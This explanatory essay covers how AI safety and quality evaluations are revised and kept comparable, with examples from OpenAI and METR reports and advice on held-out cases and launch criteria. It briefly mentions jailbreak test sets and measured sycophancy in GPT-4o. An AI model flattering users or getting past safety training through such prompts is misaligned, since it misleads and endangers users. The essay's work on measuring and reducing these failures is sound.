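OpenAI's revision of its safety tests in 2025 is unusually well documented. In August, a few months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI was still developing tests for emotional dependency, which it found hard to measure partly because the problem seemed rare. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI then defined the possible harms, measured them in tests and real conversations, asked outside experts to review its definitions, retrained the model and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped. OpenAI also made some goals in its Model Spec more explicit, such as supporting users' real-world relationships.

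In October, it added two tests. One checks whether a model breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and the other does the same for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for the October version of the model and for the August version, which OpenAI tested retrospectively. The table compares the fall in failures with OpenAI's estimate for live conversations:

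| Test | August version | October version | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | about 80% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 65% |

Failures fell further on the tests than in live use, likely in part because OpenAI built the tests around conversations its existing models had handled badly, so the August version was almost certain to do poorly. The right grade is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the models' responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

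OpenAI made both tests part of its standard pre-release checks, but a lower score didn't automatically block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both tests than the October model. In early A/B tests, the new model seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but bad responses are so rare that neither difference was clear. OpenAI launched the model.

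OpenAI has kept changing the tests. By May 2026, it had added simulated users like those it later used to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and it graded every reply instead of only the last. Three successive models scored 99.9% or 100% on the mental-health part, so even this test soon left little room to measure improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first separate tests for users under 18, covering topics including eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

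### Keeping scores comparable

Every revision makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. Suppose the shop adopts a stricter rubric and grades two versions of its assistant under both:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 70% | 55% |
| Newer version | 78% | 60% |

The newer version of the assistant scores higher than the older one under both the old rubric and the stricter new one, but someone who compares the 70% in last spring's report with the 60% in this month's will think the assistant has got worse. The stricter rubric lowers the older version's score by 15 points, to 55%, and the newer version scores 5 points above that.

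The remedy is to assign version numbers to the rubric, the test suite and the judge, record them with every score, and rescore an old version of the product whenever any of them changes. If only the rubric or judge has changed, the team can regrade stored conversations. If the test cases have changed, it has to run the old version again, so it must keep the old prompt, tools and settings. It also needs the old model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

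OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm provide a real example:

| | May 2026 report | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not yet released | 90.1% |

OpenAI warns that scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier reports, because its policies, graders and datasets change. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% in the May report but only 83.9% in the August report. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% in August is therefore higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the same report, although it looks like a slight decline from the May figure. Sol still scored lower than the June update it replaced.

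The two older models also swapped ranks between the reports. Their scores were close enough that this could be chance, but a revised test can also change the order because it rewards different qualities. When that happens, the team has to decide which test better reflects what users need.

No fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available. It had also replaced the software that runs the tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software to separate the two effects. It found that the software explained only a small part of the difference in estimates.

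The team should record the model's settings too. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games rose from 13.3% with the official set-up to 38.3% with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. GitHub changes one major variable at a time and compares each run with a known baseline, so that it can tell what caused a change in the score.

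Even if the old version is rescored, new cases drawn from its failures favour the next version. Suppose two versions each fail in 10% of situations, but share only half of those failures. On a suite made entirely from the old version's failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one 50%, even though they are equally good. OpenAI expected older models to do worse than GPT-6 Astra on one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, because the attackers had developed them against earlier models. The shop can reduce this bias by adding the new version's failures and some random conversations.

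### Changing the criteria to get a launch

A team that can change its criteria can change them to approve a launch it wants. Suppose a candidate needs 75% to launch and scores 74%. Somebody rereads its failures and decides the grader was too strict on four of them. They may be right about all four, but if nobody rereads the candidate's passes or the current version's failures, the corrections can only help the candidate.

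Repeating a test and reporting the best score also overstates performance, for the same reason that the top scorer among twenty prompts looks better than it is.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company had a good reason for a change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) describes how OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, changed it to 2% within hours, and later restored 4.2%. OpenAI also changed the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, which helps their marketing. They also noted that OpenAI's technical report didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test.

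The two rates moved together, which suggests that OpenAI had changed something about the test or its settings. Some of its other revisions raised the scores of Anthropic's models, so the changes didn't all favour Astra. A sentence explaining the changes would have made them much easier to judge. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, wants companies to publish such explanations routinely.

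Fixing the criteria before anyone sees the results, as GitHub did with its limit on missed leaks, prevents most of these problems. But a team may then be stuck with a bad criterion, since people often discover what they want only by grading. The shop can judge the current candidate under the old criteria and apply the new ones from the next launch. If the old criteria contain a plain error, such as the $54 refund, it should correct the error, regrade both versions without telling graders which is which, and report both sets of results.

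### Tuning the product to its tests

Developers who keep editing a prompt to fix failed cases can unintentionally fit the product too closely to its tests. Held-out cases, which the developers never see, can show how much this has happened. Suppose the shop has 300 open cases and 100 held-out cases of about the same difficulty. If the candidate passes 92% of the open cases but 80% of the held-out ones, the 92% probably overstates how well it would handle new cases.

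Holding cases out makes the fair comparison less precise. In the earlier example, using 100 cases instead of 400 doubles the standard error of the difference between two versions from two points to four. Held-out cases also become less reliable with use, because developers learn something about them each time they see the score and edit the prompt in response. The shop would have to keep replacing them with new cases from its logs.

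A model can similarly learn to resist a particular style of attack. OpenAI therefore generated half the prompts in one set of Astra's jailbreak tests with an attacker model it hadn't used to make training data.

Held-out cases can't reveal a fault in the rubric. If the judge scores long answers too highly, it will do the same on held-out cases, so the team also needs other evidence, such as blind human grading or random A/B audits. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to score lower for sycophancy, and the main model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on a fixed set of conversations. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found 69% less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users. The A/B tests are better evidence that people were getting less flattery, although they still depend on how well the online grader detects it.

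Separating the people who build a product from those who grade it makes it harder to bend the criteria, but Anthropic recommends only partial separation. It found that testing worked best when a dedicated team owned the infrastructure while experts and product teams wrote most of the cases and ran the tests. The tests then draw on knowledge of the users, but the people who want the launch still write many of the cases. Independent graders would have less reason to favour a candidate, but they would cost more and might reject good answers because they know the product less well. Separation alone doesn't prevent confusion either. At OpenAI, research teams calculate the scores and a central team publishes them, yet Astra's figures still changed several times.

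A shop with three developers can't afford a separate testing team, but its support manager could keep the held-out cases and approve any change to the criteria while a candidate is waiting to launch. This would take the manager a few hours a month and might sometimes delay a launch by a day or two.
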